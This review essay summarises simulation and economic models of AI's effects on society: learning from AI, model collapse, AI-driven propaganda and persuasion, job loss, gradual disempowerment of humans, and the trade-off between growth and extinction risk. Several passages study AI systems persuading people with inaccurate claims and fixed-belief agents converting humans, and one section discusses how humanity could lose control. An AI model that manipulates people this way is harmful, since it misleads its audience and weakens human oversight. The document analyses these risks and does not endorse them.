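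After each step, the AI's success rate is set to the population's average, and asking the AI carries no penalty. The population's long-run score was about 0.58 with or without the AI. The score stayed the same when Collins and colleagues made copying other people less reliable or raised the penalty for it, which made the AI more attractive by comparison.

(The paper's formulas don't show why anyone would copy, since copiers do worse in them at every mix of habits. They seem to leave out that agents with the wrong behaviour die more often, which makes the survivors better than average to copy.)

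Collins and colleagues then changed how people or the AI learn:

| Change | Effect on the population's score |
|---|---|
| The AI is unavailable whenever agents would do better alone | None, although agents use AI much less |
| Agents test the AI's answer and learn for themselves if it fails | Rises |
| The AI updates less often | Little at first, then falls |
| The AI also learns from the world, cheaply and reliably | Rises substantially |
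| The AI also learns from the world, cheaply but often wrongly | Falls, unless agents test its answers |

Testing the AI's answer helps because an agent can still learn alone if the answer fails. If the AI is right 58 per cent of the time, an agent who does this succeeds about 84 per cent of the time. The AI then learns from a better-informed population. The benefit is smaller when the world changes very fast.

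That result depends on agents knowing, without any effort, whether an answer worked. A cook can test a recipe by tasting the dish, but a voter who asks what a tax will do has no such test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that in political conversations, the share of false claims people heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up.

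Using AI could also weaken people's own ability to learn. Collins and colleagues modelled this by reducing an agent's ability by 10 per cent each time it learned from the AI, so that seven uses roughly halved it. The population then did worse than with testing alone. The population recovered if agents could also copy other people, even at a higher cost, because they gradually stopped using the AI.

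*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) extends the simulation to several AI systems and finds that directing each learner to a suitable source also raises the population's score. This requires knowing which source is suitable, which presents the same difficulty as knowing whether an answer is right.

The finding that AI makes no difference depends on the assumption that AI only averages what people already know. This is no longer true in mathematics, where OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem when no human knew the answer. It is still closer to true for local news, because somebody has to gather the information firsthand.

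The simulation also treats behaviour as either right or wrong. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) instead models degrees of skill, and assumes that relying on AI raises the average skill people learn but makes their skill levels more alike. A society could then do better today but have fewer exceptional people who improve on what they were taught.

### Model collapse

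The AI in Collins and colleagues' basic simulation copies people perfectly. Real models copy imperfectly, and other models wrote some of the text they learn from. Model collapse is the deterioration of generative models when each generation trains on the output of earlier ones, and it starts with the loss of rare knowledge.

Sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a word appears once in a text of 30,000 words, and a model writes a new text of the same length in which each word appears, on average, as often as before. There is about a 37 per cent chance that the new text omits the word. If it does, a later model trained only on that text can never recover it. For a word that appears five times in the original, the chance of omission is below 1 per cent.

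Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested this with a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. The first generation trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later one on text from its predecessor, mixed with varying amounts of fresh text from the book. After 12 generations, the training text still contained the following share of its original rare words:

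| Fresh human text in each generation | Rare words remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 20 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 49 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 86 per cent |

When every generation kept all the earlier texts, no rare words disappeared. Even 10 per cent fresh text preserved more rare words than its size suggests. The fresh text alone contained only 15 per cent of them, but each generation also passed on some of the rare words that earlier fresh text had supplied.

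Le combines this loss with Rogers' paradox in one formula. In the long run, the share of facts that a line of models gets right is

q = φ/(1 − (1 − φ)σ(1 − u))

Here φ is the probability that fresh data supply a given fact, σ is the probability that copying preserves it, and u is the probability that the fact changes between generations. When φ is 0.4, the models eventually know everything if copying is perfect and facts never change. If copying loses 10 per cent of facts, or if 10 per cent of facts change, the long-run share of facts the models know, q, is 0.87. If both happen, it is 0.78. Although the two problems lower q equally, a fact lost in copying leaves the model with no answer, while a fact that has changed leaves it with a confident wrong answer.

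Le checked the formula by training models on 2,000 invented facts that changed at a set rate. Accuracy fell and outdated answers increased as the facts changed faster. For all but the most common facts, the formula predicted both to within about three percentage points on average, using measurements from a world where the facts stayed the same.

### Why people might keep using a model that is getting worse

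Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, argue that if AI gets worse as more people use it, people would stop using it only after it had done much damage.

In this model, people work in pairs. Each person can do their share of the work, let AI do it, or do nothing, and the partners split the benefit equally. People copy the most rewarding choice. Using AI takes less effort than doing the work oneself, but AI's work becomes less valuable as more people use it, because more of the next model's training data then comes from AI.

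With one of the paper's own sets of numbers, a person's share of the work costs 2 in effort and is worth 4.5 to the pair. Letting AI do it costs 1.5. The AI's work is also worth 4.5 if hardly anyone uses AI, but only 2.5 if everyone does. Without AI, everyone works and gains 2.5. The first person to use AI saves 0.5 and loses nothing, so its use spreads:

| People using AI | Value of AI's work | Average gain per person |
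|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 2.50 |
| 12.5 per cent | 4.25 | 2.53 |
| 25 per cent | 4.0 | 2.50 |
| 50 per cent | 3.5 | 2.25 |

In the model, society does best when one person in eight uses AI, but use spreads until half of people do. Use stops spreading there because AI's work is then worth 1 less than a person's, and the user bears half of that loss, which equals the 0.5 saved by using AI. The user's partner bears the other half. Everyone ends up with a tenth less than before AI existed.

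Baumann and colleagues prove that society always loses if people would have done a task without AI and end up in a stable mixture of human and AI work. The average loss equals the fraction of people using AI times what each of them saves by using it.

The outcome is different for work that nobody would do without AI. If the work is worth only 3.5, a person who does it gets 1.75 back for an effort of 2, so nobody bothers. The paper's examples then give:

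| Task | Most value AI can lose | Average gain without AI | Average gain with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would do it anyway | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| People would do it anyway | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Nobody would do it without AI | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Nobody would do it without AI | 2 | 0 | about 0.38 |

A more severe collapse isn't always worse for society. In the second row, the loss is 0.25. If AI could lose only 1 in value, everyone would use it and the loss would be 0.5. If it could lose 4, people would give up on it much sooner and the loss would be about 0.13.

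Habit can lead people to use AI for work that it makes worse. In another example, people use the same approach for routine work, which benefits from AI, and for their best work, which suffers from it. The average loss grows from 0.12 to 0.75 as routine work rises from none of their time to 56 per cent, because people who get used to AI for routine reports also use it for their best work. Once routine work takes up more than about 62 per cent of their time, AI makes people better off, because without it they would do neither kind of work.

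To derive these losses, Baumann and colleagues assume that as AI use spreads, the quality of AI's work falls until it is clearly worse than people's. They don't derive this decline from how developers train models, and their proof doesn't require it to be linear.

One objection is that a developer can keep offering last year's model if the new one is worse, so quality would never fall in an unchanging world. Keeping the old model helps less in journalism or science, because it gradually goes out of date, as copied knowledge does in Rogers' paradox.

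### Do developers train on unfiltered AI text?

New models have plenty of AI text to learn from. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 23 to 24 per cent of the web pages that crawlers can reach contained text that AI had written or edited, and that this share is rising at an increasing rate. The share in training data may differ, because developers choose which pages they train on.

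Researchers disagree about how much AI text in training data is dangerous. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on AI output, but adding AI output to the real data in each generation, instead of replacing the real data, can reduce the damage. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that training data with as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic content can halt a model's progress.

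Much of this disagreement may come from ignoring how developers filter training data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) points out that developers often remove poor AI output before training, while the earlier theory assumed they don't. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on verified AI output worked better than training on unverified output and, in some settings, better than using the full human-written dataset.

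In Le's experiment with Darwin's book, a filter that kept the AI text most typical of the original left only 2 per cent of the rare words, while one that kept a random half left 20 per cent. Selecting typical text removes the same knowledge that collapse destroys first. A filter needs to use outside information about whether the text is true, which is easier to get for a computer program or a proof than for a news report.

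The steep decline in Baumann and colleagues' model therefore looks avoidable where someone can check AI's work with little effort. Where checking is harder, models still need people to supply fresh knowledge, and those people may prefer to ask AI. Le shows mathematically that some people must keep making the effort to find things out, whether or not the world changes.

### Evolving propaganda

People learn both facts and opinions from AI. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulates a video platform with 10 AI agents and 20 humans. Each agent holds one of ten beliefs, numbered 0 to 9, which stand for positions on a contentious issue. The model follows individual messages, unlike the models in which average opinion flips at an equilibrium threshold.

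At each step, agents send messages and see up to four from other agents, mostly those who are influential or similar to them. Their beliefs can shift towards what they see, especially if it is close to what they already believe and comes from an agent they trust. After every 50 steps, the strategies for choosing messages evolve. Strategies that attract more views spread, but they incur a small penalty for messages that differ from the sender's own belief.

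Bossens and colleagues then gave the AI agents advantages. AI agents could post twice as often as humans, evolve five times as often, have more influence on recommendations, or hold a belief that never changes:

| Advantage for AI agents | AI share of views | Humans holding belief 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Faster evolution | 36 per cent | 5 per cent |
| More frequent posting | 49 per cent | 5 per cent |
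| More influence | 68 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Belief permanently 0 | 34 per cent | 48 per cent |
| All of these | 84 per cent | 49 per cent |

The AI share of views rose as high as 95 per cent when recommendations gave the most weight to influence, but this share had almost no effect on persuasion. AI agents with fixed opinions converted nearly half of the humans with a third of the views, and that proportion hardly changed when they gained another 50 percentage points of views. Faster evolution alone barely changed the AI share of views or the proportion of humans converted.

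The propaganda result therefore depends on the assumption that the AI systems never change their minds. Ten equally stubborn humans would presumably have had much the same effect, since the two groups in that row don't differ in any other way. The assumption is realistic for propaganda, because an operator can easily tell an AI system to keep defending one position.

The 49 per cent figure is also an average over four assumptions about how trust changes. With all the advantages, the AI agents converted 72 per cent of humans if trust never changed, 35 per cent if people came to trust agents who did well, and 22 per cent if trust changed at random. The share converted reached 85 per cent when Bossens and colleagues stopped half of the channels from affecting each agent's beliefs.

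A thousandfold increase in the penalty for insincere messages reduced the share from 38 to 30 per cent when people came to trust successful agents, but had no effect in the other three cases. The penalty applies to insincere messages, not false ones, so an AI agent whose belief is permanently 0 can promote that belief without penalty.

Bossens and colleagues also recommend limiting how often each channel can post. Their results suggest that this would reduce AI's share of views but change beliefs little. Their advice to listen to many different sources has better support. In a simulation with 100 AI agents and 200 humans, only 12 per cent of the humans adopted belief 0, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance. Bossens and colleagues attribute this to the wider choice of sources. The worrying results may therefore apply more to small, closed circles than to large platforms.

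### How persuasive AI is to real people

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported a series of experiments that directly tested how well AI persuades people. The current version of the study covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated the policy again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

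AI changed people's ratings by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, including four world champions. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

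AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, that number fell to about 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The Digital Ecosystem does not include this mechanism, because each of its messages is a single number without arguments.

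The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect after about four and a half months. People in the Digital Ecosystem have no opinion of their own to return to, so the simulation probably overstates how long one message's effect lasts. Propaganda that reaches people every week could still have a lasting effect, but these experiments did not test that.

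The studies also paid participants for their attention. Outside a study, few people will spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger's chatbot. Opposing sides can also both use AI, and if their systems are equally persuasive, some of their influence should cancel out. However, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the systems could still decide which positions the systems will argue for.

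Participants in these conversations could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims, though Bossens and colleagues hope that people can learn to detect deception. Labeling messages as AI-generated may not help either, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labels did not make the messages less persuasive. For now, the accuracy of what AI tells people probably depends more on its developers and operators than on its audience.

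## AI as a working population: output, jobs and human influence

The belief models treat AI as something people listen to. Other researchers count AI agents as workers and ask how much a society would produce with them and how many people would still have jobs.

### From assistants to producers

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, add AI to an economy in five steps and simulate 20 years, mostly with Chinese data. In the first step, people work alone and produce

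Y = φN^α R^(1−α)

where N is the number of workers, R is the capital they work with, such as machines and buildings, and φ is their efficiency. With α at about 0.59, doubling both workers and capital doubles output, while doubling the workers alone raises it by 50 per cent.

In the second step, AI agents become assistants that take 15 per cent of the capital but make people more productive with the rest. After 20 years, output is 23.4 per cent higher than without AI. The formula gives a gain of about 21.8 per cent at the start, so two decades of improving AI add only 1.6 points. Qian and Liu base the strength of the effect on an experiment in which programmers with a coding assistant finished a task 55.8 per cent faster, and they apply that figure to the whole economy.

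The third step contains the equation that makes output accelerate. It multiplies output by

1 + ηp²

where p is the number of AI agents per human worker and η is the strength of the network effect, the extra value that agents create by sharing information. The number of agents grows by the same 5 million every year, taking p from 0.19 to 0.32, but the square of p grows by more each year than the year before.

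In Qian and Liu's simulation, network effects add only 0.15 per cent to output in the first year and 0.40 per cent in the twentieth, although they call these effects "key accelerators". Those figures fit an η of 0.04, but the stated value is 0.07, which would give gains of about 0.3 and 0.7 per cent.

The square comes from Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users. If the multiplier were 1 + ηp instead, the network would add more (about 1.4 per cent at first and 2.3 per cent at the end), but output would not accelerate. The acceleration therefore comes from the choice of exponent, and it has little effect at these values of p.

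The formula sets no upper limit on output, which matters a great deal once agents outnumber people. Qian and Liu estimate the initial number of agents from the number of people who use AI at work, so p starts well below 1. If the model counted running copies instead, three agents per worker would raise output by 63 per cent, ten would multiply it by eight, and a hundred by 701.

In the fourth step, AI agents produce independently, using their own share of the capital, and society's output is the sum of what people and AI produce. The fifth step applies the network multiplier to AI's part. Output is then much higher and grows faster than when AI only assists.

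The calibration is the main reason. Qian and Liu estimate human efficiency from China's output in 2010, calculate what people would have produced at that efficiency in 2019, and attribute the rest of China's 2019 output to 100 million AI agents. In the model, AI therefore accounts for about 40 per cent of the Chinese economy three years before ChatGPT was released. This share includes any other productivity gains from those years, such as those from workers moving from farms to factories.

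Adding agents does not by itself make the fifth step accelerate either. If AI's capability and capital stay the same, each additional agent adds less than the one before until there are about 0.92 agents per worker. The simulation ends below that level, at 0.32 agents per worker.

### China and the United States

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, apply the five steps to both countries. With people working alone, the United States produces about 1.76 times as much as China. Network effects then add 0.31 per cent to US output at first and 0.87 per cent by the end, compared with 0.15 and 0.42 per cent for China. The US gain is larger because the simulation starts with 0.28 agents per worker in the United States and 0.19 in China, and squaring turns that ratio of about 1.4 into one of about 2.1.

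In Qian and Liu's model, China starts to catch up with the United States when AI produces independently. The model adds 5 million agents a year in China and about 1.5 million in the United States. Qian and Liu increase China's yearly additions by a fifth over the simulation because Chinese factories have installed industrial robots at an accelerating rate. They also assume that the efficiency of Chinese AI rises towards the American level while that of American AI stays constant, which makes it almost certain that China will narrow the gap. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the model's design and parameters.

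All five steps keep the number of human workers fixed, so AI can take people's capital but never their jobs.

### AI that learns from the workers it replaces

Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, let AI do both. In their model, AI improves by learning from people who use it at work, and loses capability over time as errors appear. If H is the fraction of people with jobs and A is AI's capability, then

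(dA/dt)/A = μH − δ

where μ is how fast AI learns and δ is how fast its capability decays. As AI becomes more capable, employers more often get the chance to replace a worker. The employer and the worker then renegotiate. If AI is worth more to the employer than the job is worth to both of them together, the worker has to go. Otherwise the worker stays, usually for lower pay.

The economy can end up in three different equilibria:

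| Equilibrium | What happens | Long-run employment |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | AI decays faster than it can learn, even with normal employment | 95 per cent |
| Some AI | Employers replace workers until AI learns only as fast as it decays | 73 per cent |
| Unbounded AI | Employers keep their workers, and AI improves forever | 95 per cent |

In the middle case, AI stops improving when μH equals δ, so employment settles at δ/μ. With the values that Wang and Wong choose for the United States, this is 0.462/0.632, or about 73 per cent. Employment therefore falls from 95 to 73 per cent, which is the 23 per cent loss they predict, and about half of the fall happens in the first five years. Output per worker rises by 366 per cent, to about 4.7 times its starting level, so total output grows to about 3.6 times its starting level despite the fall in employment.

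Wang and Wong compare AI to a predator and workers to its prey, because AI grows by using workers' experience and then reduces their number. In some versions of the model, the two populations oscillate around their equilibrium with shrinking swings, but with the US parameter values they approach it without oscillating.

The formula δ/μ contains nothing about the labour market, so the job loss depends entirely on two properties of AI, and neither has a solid measurement behind it. Wang and Wong take the rate of decay from Moore's law, which describes how fast computer chips improve. They take the learning speed from a typical machine-learning setting of 0.001, which they treat as the amount an AI system learns in an hour. That setting is really the size of each adjustment during training and has no fixed relation to time. They cite a range of 0.0001 to 0.01 for it. Changing one value at a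 time gives:

| Change to the calibration | Employment if employers replace workers |
|---|---|
| None | 73 per cent |
| AI's capability halves in 3 years without learning, not 1.5 | 37 per cent |
| It halves in 1 year | 95 per cent (AI never takes off) |
| The learning setting is 0.01 | 7 per cent |
| The learning setting is 0.0001 | 95 per cent (AI never takes off) |

One of their checks against outside evidence also seems to fail. In their model, output per worker grows by 7.08 per cent a year over the first decade, which they describe as consistent with a Goldman Sachs forecast. That forecast was for AI to raise world output by 7 per cent in total over ten years.

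Wang and Wong's model is more useful for its mechanism than for its numbers. Workers teach AI, which benefits every employer, but an employer deciding whether to replace a worker ignores that benefit. They therefore find that a subsidy for jobs at risk from AI would raise social welfare by 26.6 per cent at first and 52.1 per cent after two decades.

They also find that when employers have most of the bargaining power, the same economy can end up with either some AI or unbounded AI, depending on what people expect. In that case, present-day data couldn't show which outcome the economy was heading towards.

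### Three scenarios to 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) look only a few years ahead. They divide the economy into tasks and ask what fraction AI could do, how often people would use it for those tasks, and how much more productive it would make the work. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of all tasks by 2030 and people use it for 60 per cent of those, so it affects 30 per cent of the economy's work. It makes that work about 2.2 times as productive, and in nine cases out of ten it replaces the worker instead of assisting them.

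People who lose office, sales or professional jobs then have to look for other work, such as construction or care. The results for 2030 are:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios and say that current data can't rule out any of them. They also asked 10,980 American adults the questions, and the median answers imply something close to the substantial scenario.

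The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic, as an AI developer, has an interest in how people see its technology. The measure of how widely people use AI is also based partly on use of Anthropic's own model, Claude. The authors state that the views are their own. An online version of the paper's model lets anyone change the assumptions, so readers don't have to take them on trust.

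One of the most important assumptions is how quickly wages adjust, which has nothing to do with AI. Employers lay people off if wages adjust slowly, but keep them at lower pay if wages adjust at once. In the extreme scenario, 17.9 per cent of workers in office, sales and professional jobs become unemployed, and wages in those jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than without AI. If wages were fully flexible, only 2.6 per cent would be unemployed but wages would be 42 per cent lower, so a low unemployment rate could hide severe losses for these workers.

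The model leaves out robots that could do physical work and the possibility that unemployed people spend less and so cause further layoffs. Both would make the extreme scenario worse for workers. The model also accounts for faster research leading to better AI only through its assumptions, so AI might improve faster than in the extreme scenario.

### Unemployment as water in a bathtub

System dynamics describes an economy as stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, and flows, which fill or drain them. The number of unemployed people is a stock. If 1 per cent of workers lose their jobs each month and 23 per cent of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at 1/24 of the labour force, or about 4.2 per cent. If AI raises monthly job losses to 1.5 per cent, it settles at 6.1 per cent. The modeller adds feedback by making flows depend on stocks, often after a delay. For example, high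 unemployment might lead a government to pay for retraining, which helps people find jobs two years later.

In *System Dynamics Analysis of AI's Socioeconomic Impact*, Moosavihaghighi builds a much larger model of this kind for the United States. In one loop, AI investment raises productivity and wealth, which pay for more AI investment. In another, government policies improve people's skills and chances of finding work.

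In one simulation, the expansion of DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese AI model, raises American unemployment to 6.5 per cent by 2035 without intervention. Retraining, a progressive tax on AI and employment quotas keep it at 4.8 per cent. They also reduce the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has everything), from 0.52 to 0.42. It was 0.447 in 2024, so these policies would undo about three quarters of the rise between 2000 and 2024. That seems optimistic, and a simulation can't test it because the modeller decides how strongly each policy affects jobs and incomes.

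### What output leaves out

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, while labour's share of income falls from 60 to about 45 per cent. Workers as a group therefore earn about the same as they would without AI (0.45 × 132 is about 60), and almost all of the gain goes to owners of capital. A transfer of about 9 per cent of output would compensate the workers who lose. Whether anyone would make that transfer depends on who has power, which none of these production models includes.

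Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this power without any AI system trying to seize it. In their account, institutions serve people partly because people control them directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

The next premise is that AI will become cheaper or better than people in most of these roles, and that competition will push organisations to use it. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that uses AI instead. A government could then fund itself by taxing AI companies, as some governments now do with oil revenue, and would have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy or content.

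Direct control would also weaken. People without wages have less to spend, so companies respond less to what they want. Protesters have less leverage if the police and the economy can function without human workers. Kulveit and colleagues add that people can't count on one institution to correct another, because economic power influences politics and culture, which in turn influence the economy. They conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over society while the economy keeps growing.

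They make this argument without equations, but a small model with invented numbers can show how output can rise while people's influence falls. Suppose a government taxes all output at 30 per cent and wants only to maximise the revenue left after its spending. If it spends s on schools and hospitals, people produce 40√s. It does best by spending 36, at which point people produce 240 and pay 72 in tax. Now suppose AI halves what people can contribute, to 20√s, and produces 600 by itself. The government then does best by spending only 9. Total output has risen from 240 to 660, but spending on people has fallen by three quarters.

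If voters can force the government to spend 15 per cent of output on them, the result reverses and spending rises from 36 to about 123. The main question is therefore whether voters can still force this spending when the government no longer needs them for anything except their votes.

In the middle case of Wang and Wong's model, employment likewise stops falling at 73 per cent only because AI needs people to learn from. If the model is changed so that AI can offset half of its decay by learning from its own experience, employment falls to about 37 per cent. If AI can offset more than all of its decay and employers keep replacing workers, employment falls towards zero while output keeps growing. In Lo and Zhao's selection model, AI similarly has less reason to help people as it needs them less for its own restoration.

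### Do institutions serve only the people they need?

Pensioners and Norway both suggest that established rights can outlast the need that helped create them. Most pensioners don't work, and many cost the state more than they pay in tax, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. But there is no example yet of a government that needed nobody. Pensioners have working children who expect to grow old, and Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to run the country.

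People could also own the AI. Labour's share of income can fall without humanity's share falling, because someone still receives the extra capital income in the extreme scenario. If everyone held shares in AI companies, they could all live well without wages. But most people own little capital today, so this would take an enormous redistribution, which would be easier while workers can still strike. Ownership also depends on courts and governments to enforce it, so the question of whom they serve arises here too.

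A more hopeful objection is that AI systems that do what their users want would help people notice the problem and organise against it. This could work, but such systems can also make the problem worse. If every company asks its AI how to beat its rivals and the answer is to employ fewer people, the companies together produce a result that few of their owners would have chosen. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether AI helps people cooperate more than it helps them compete.

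Finally, people may remain necessary for much longer than the argument assumes. In the extreme scenario, wages for electricians, construction workers and others whose jobs AI doesn't directly affect are 34 per cent higher than without AI, because there is more demand for work that only people can do. These workers would have more bargaining power in 2030 than now. But Korinek and colleagues get this result by assuming that robots make no rapid progress before then, and they stop at 2030 largely because they don't expect that assumption to hold much longer.

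## Whether opportunity and threat trade off

People often describe AI as a trade-off between opportunity and threat. But a technology can have large benefits and serious dangers without forcing anyone to choose between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can introduce AI in three ways:

| Policy | Rise in income | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly, with safety tests | 20 per cent | 1 per cent |
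| Fast, with safety tests | 30 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Fast, without tests, so accidents keep interrupting work | 25 per cent | 8 per cent |

A government that skips the tests can gain both income and safety by introducing them. Once it has done so, it can raise income further only by accepting more risk, so benefit and risk trade off among the best available choices.

Other patterns are easy to confuse with a trade-off. If there is a threshold, more AI does little harm below it and a great deal above it, so stopping just short secures most of the benefit. If the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first, slowing both equally doesn't change it. Benefit and safety can also rise together.

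The earlier models fall under different patterns, depending partly on what they measure:

| Model | Outcome measured | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion (Contucci and colleagues) | Average opinion | Threshold in the AI share |
| Competition for resources | Human and AI numbers | Threshold beyond which humans die out |
| Mutualism | Human and AI numbers | Both rise together |
| Critical size (Crawley and Tanaka) | Number of AI agents | Threshold |
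| Selection (Lo and Zhao's coupled simulations) | Human and AI numbers | Race between human and AI growth |
| Learning from AI (Collins and colleagues) | Share of people who know the best behaviour | Benefit and safety rise together if people test AI's answers |
| Model collapse (Baumann and colleagues) | Value of AI's work and average gain | Both rise if AI use falls from a half to an eighth; below that they trade off |
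| Production (Wang and Wong) | Output and employment | Trade-off, unless AI keeps improving without replacing workers |

### From numbers to values

A population model can predict how many people and AI systems there will be, but not whether that is good. In the earlier competition example, each AI system takes up as much human capacity as a fifth of a person. Suppose also that each system produces as much as one person, and that people share everything equally:

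| AI capacity (billions) | People (billions) | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 16 |

Someone who cares only about the number of people prefers the first row, and someone who cares only about average income wants as much AI as possible without reaching 50, where humans die out. Only a person who cares about both faces a trade-off, and the equations don't determine how much income makes up for a smaller population.

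The example contains no risk either, because its threshold is known. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 40 and 60 billion with equal probability, each extra billion of AI capacity in that range would raise survivors' income and add 5 percentage points to the chance of extinction. This uncertainty creates a trade-off between income and survival, and choosing a level of capacity requires putting a value on both.

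### How long to run a dangerous technology

The economist Charles Jones supplies such a valuation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI technology that raises consumption by a fraction g for every year people use it, but kills everyone with probability δ per year. People choose how many years, T, to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount forever. The aim is to maximise

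e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the probability of survival. The second is the utility, u, that survivors get from consumption. Today's consumption is c₀, and death has a utility of zero.

One more year of AI loses a fraction δ of everything life is worth, δu(c). It also raises consumption by gc, which is worth gc times u′(c), the value of a little extra consumption. It pays to continue until the two are equal, which happens when

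u(c)/(c·u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American, because average consumption is about $40,000 a year and government agencies' figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000.

With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so people should run the AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption instead of 6. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

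With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The value of a year of life is then 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption has grown. For that value to reach 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 per cent a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one third.

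Risk aversion measures how fast extra consumption loses value, and is 1 for logarithmic utility. If risk aversion is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, the utility of consumption c is 7 − 1/c. Utility is then 6 today and can never exceed 7, however much consumption grows. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 per cent. That growth takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

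Jones calls his two yearly risks, 1 and 2 per cent, "completely made up". At 2 per cent, g/δ is only 5, which is less than 6, so people should never start. The same formula also gives results for smaller risks:

| Yearly risk | Logarithmic utility | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0 years | 0 years |
| 1 per cent | 40 years, 33 per cent chance of extinction | 4.5 years, 4 per cent |
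| 0.5 per cent | 140 years, 50 per cent | 11 years, 5 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 940 years, 61 per cent | 27 years, 3 per cent |

Under logarithmic utility, making AI safer leads people to accept a higher overall chance of extinction, because they use it for much longer. At a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent, they would accept about a 50 per cent chance of extinction to become more than a million times richer. Few people would take that gamble, which is a good reason to doubt logarithmic utility at such extremes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats risk aversion above 1 as realistic, and finds that a benevolent planner would then avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

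Jones's model assumes that opportunity and threat trade off, so it can't show whether they do. In the model, every year of AI adds both growth and risk, and stopping is perfectly safe. If that assumption holds, the model shows when to stop.

### Longer lives

The results change if AI also keeps people alive. In his second model, Jones compares a world without AI, where consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, with a world that takes a single gamble on AI. With risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is:

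| If the gamble succeeds | Life expectancy stays at 100 years | Life expectancy doubles to 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption grows by 10 per cent a year | 4.9 per cent | 29 per cent |
| Consumption becomes infinite at once | 7.1 per cent | 30 per cent |

In the model, even infinite wealth adds little to a person's utility because the utility from wealth is capped. The cap does not apply to extra years of life, so a person can weigh them directly against the chance of dying.

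The argument for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on medical benefits. It also holds only if people can't get the same benefits more safely. If narrower AI systems could find the treatments with little danger, longer lives would be no reason to accept the riskier kind.

### Spending to reduce the risk

People can also pay to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much current consumption people should give up for safety. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

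In his main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years. Safety work can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP on it would eliminate a quarter of the risk. The best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

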